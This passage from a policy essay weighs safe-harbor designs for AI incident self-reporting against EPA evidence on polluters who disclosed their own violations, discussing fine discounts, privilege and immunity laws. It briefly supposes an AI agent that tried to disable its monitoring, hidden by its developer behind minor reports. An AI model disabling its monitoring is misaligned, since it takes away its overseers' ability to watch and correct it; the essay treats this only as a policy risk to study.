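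The developer first decides whether to spend $3 million on a safeguard that would prevent the incident. An incident would cost it $4 million on average without the offer and $4 million for certain with it, so the safeguard is worth buying either way. The offer therefore leaves the developer as careful as before, and the regulator no longer has to investigate companies that have confessed. If reporting were free, however, the developer would save $3 million by skipping the safeguard and reporting the incident afterward.

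The right discount depends on the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 20%, a developer that reports should pay $4 million of the $20 million fine, and if it is 80%, $16 million. Kaplow and Shavell write that a suspect who confesses right after a crime should get a large reduction, while one who confesses when the police already have strong evidence should get a small one. By that logic, Anthropic deserves a larger discount for reporting intrusions that the victims hadn't noticed than OpenAI does for admitting its role in a breach that Hugging Face had already announced.

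Regulators would find this hard to apply to AI because they don't know how likely they are to discover an incident inside a company, and the chance differs from one incident to the next. If they set the payment at $4 million, a developer that knows its incident has only a 5% chance of being discovered will stay silent, because silence costs it $1 million on average. Kaplow and Shavell recognized that some people keep quiet because they know detection is unlikely, while others underestimate the risk or don't realize they have done anything reportable.

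The model also assumes that a company can discover its own violations at no cost. Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts to find its incidents. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) notes that a company will pay for such searches only if reporting saves it money, so the payment for a reported violation has to be somewhat lower than the expected fine for an unreported one. This weakens deterrence a little, but may be worthwhile if the search lets the company repair damage sooner.

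Kaplow and Shavell's argument supports a discount on fines but not immunity from liability, because the argument depends on the reporter still paying the expected penalty.

### What happened when polluters reported themselves

The best evidence on companies comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under its Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, a company pays no punitive fine for a violation that it finds through systematic checks, reports within 21 days and corrects within 60. If it found the violation some other way, the EPA cuts that fine by 75%. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

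The company must also repay whatever it saved by breaking the rules. In Stafford's example, a facility that failed to test its waste for several months would still owe the cost of the tests. This keeps companies from breaking a rule on purpose and then confessing. A similar rule for AI could charge a developer for the monitoring it should have bought, even if the regulator waived the rest of the fine.

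Companies use the policy. EPA's *FY25 annual report enforcement and compliance* (2026) counts 538 voluntary disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities. But in cases from 1994 to 1999, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that 91.5% of the violations disclosed under the policy concerned reporting or record-keeping, compared with 17% of those EPA found by its usual methods. In one group of 600 violations, 511 came from the telephone company GTE, which had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid.

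Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that some companies may have disclosed minor violations to distract regulators from worse ones. An AI safe harbor could have the same problem. A developer might report dozens of agents that exceeded a spending limit but leave out an agent that tried to disable its monitoring. A regulator that measured success by the number of reports would count this as a success.

Even so, companies that reported themselves did better afterward. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations to others in the same industries with similar enforcement records. After disclosing, the facilities had 20% fewer accidental toxic releases, such as those from ruptured tanks, than expected from the comparison group. The published version (Toffel and Short, 2011) also found that companies complied better with the law after reporting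 themselves.

In the 2008 version, nearly all the improvement came from facilities with clean recent records, whose accidental releases fell by 23%. Facilities with recent violations showed no significant improvement. Facilities chose whether to disclose, so some that improved may have had managers who were already planning to run them better. Facilities that disclosed and those that didn't had similar trends beforehand, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. For AI, the result suggests a safe harbor might help careful developers improve but do little for careless ones.

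Regulators rewarded disclosure with fewer inspections, but the studies differ on which facilities benefited. Toffel and Short, who studied air pollution, found that inspections fell only for facilities with clean records. Stafford, who studied hazardous waste, found that facilities with poor records benefited more, and warned that companies might disclose strategically to avoid inspections. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by not promising fewer inspections in return for disclosure.

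The most direct test of the deterrence objection comes from state laws that went further than EPA's policy. Some states made companies' environmental audits privileged, and others waived all penalties for violations that companies reported themselves. State lawmakers called these waivers immunity, but they were an extreme form of enforcement relief because they covered regulators' penalties. Guerrero and Innes compared toxic emissions from 93 industries across the fifty states between 1989 and 2003.

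In the main estimates from an earlier version of *Self-Policing Statutes*, privilege reduced emissions by 8–16%, while complete immunity from penalties raised them by about 5–12%. The published version (Guerrero and Innes, 2013) reached the same conclusion. Guerrero and Innes's explanation is that privilege encouraged companies to look for problems, whereas complete immunity removed too much of the reason to avoid them.

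Of the 22 states with immunity laws, 20 also had privilege laws. Adding the two estimated effects suggests that emissions in those 20 states were still about 4% lower than they would have been with neither law. The immunity laws also had looser conditions than EPA's policy, so part of the harm linked to them may have come from weak conditions rather than from the size of the discount.

If AI companies respond as polluters did, the AI Incident Reporting Act has the safer design, because it would protect the report but let regulators impose penalties based on other evidence. The safe harbor in *Frontier AI Auditing* could offer either reduced penalties or immunity, and the pollution results favor reduced penalties. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also opposes blanket immunity for companies that obtain a safety certificate.

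But state privilege laws operated alongside inspectors, required emissions reports and the threat of punishment. The EPA concluded 2,127 civil enforcement cases in the 2025 fiscal year. An AI company that received the same privilege without that pressure might keep its audits secret. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, proposes both requiring companies to report high-risk incidents and protecting those that report in good faith.

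A duty to report may itself make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies improved their security to avoid reporting a breach. Some of the laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.
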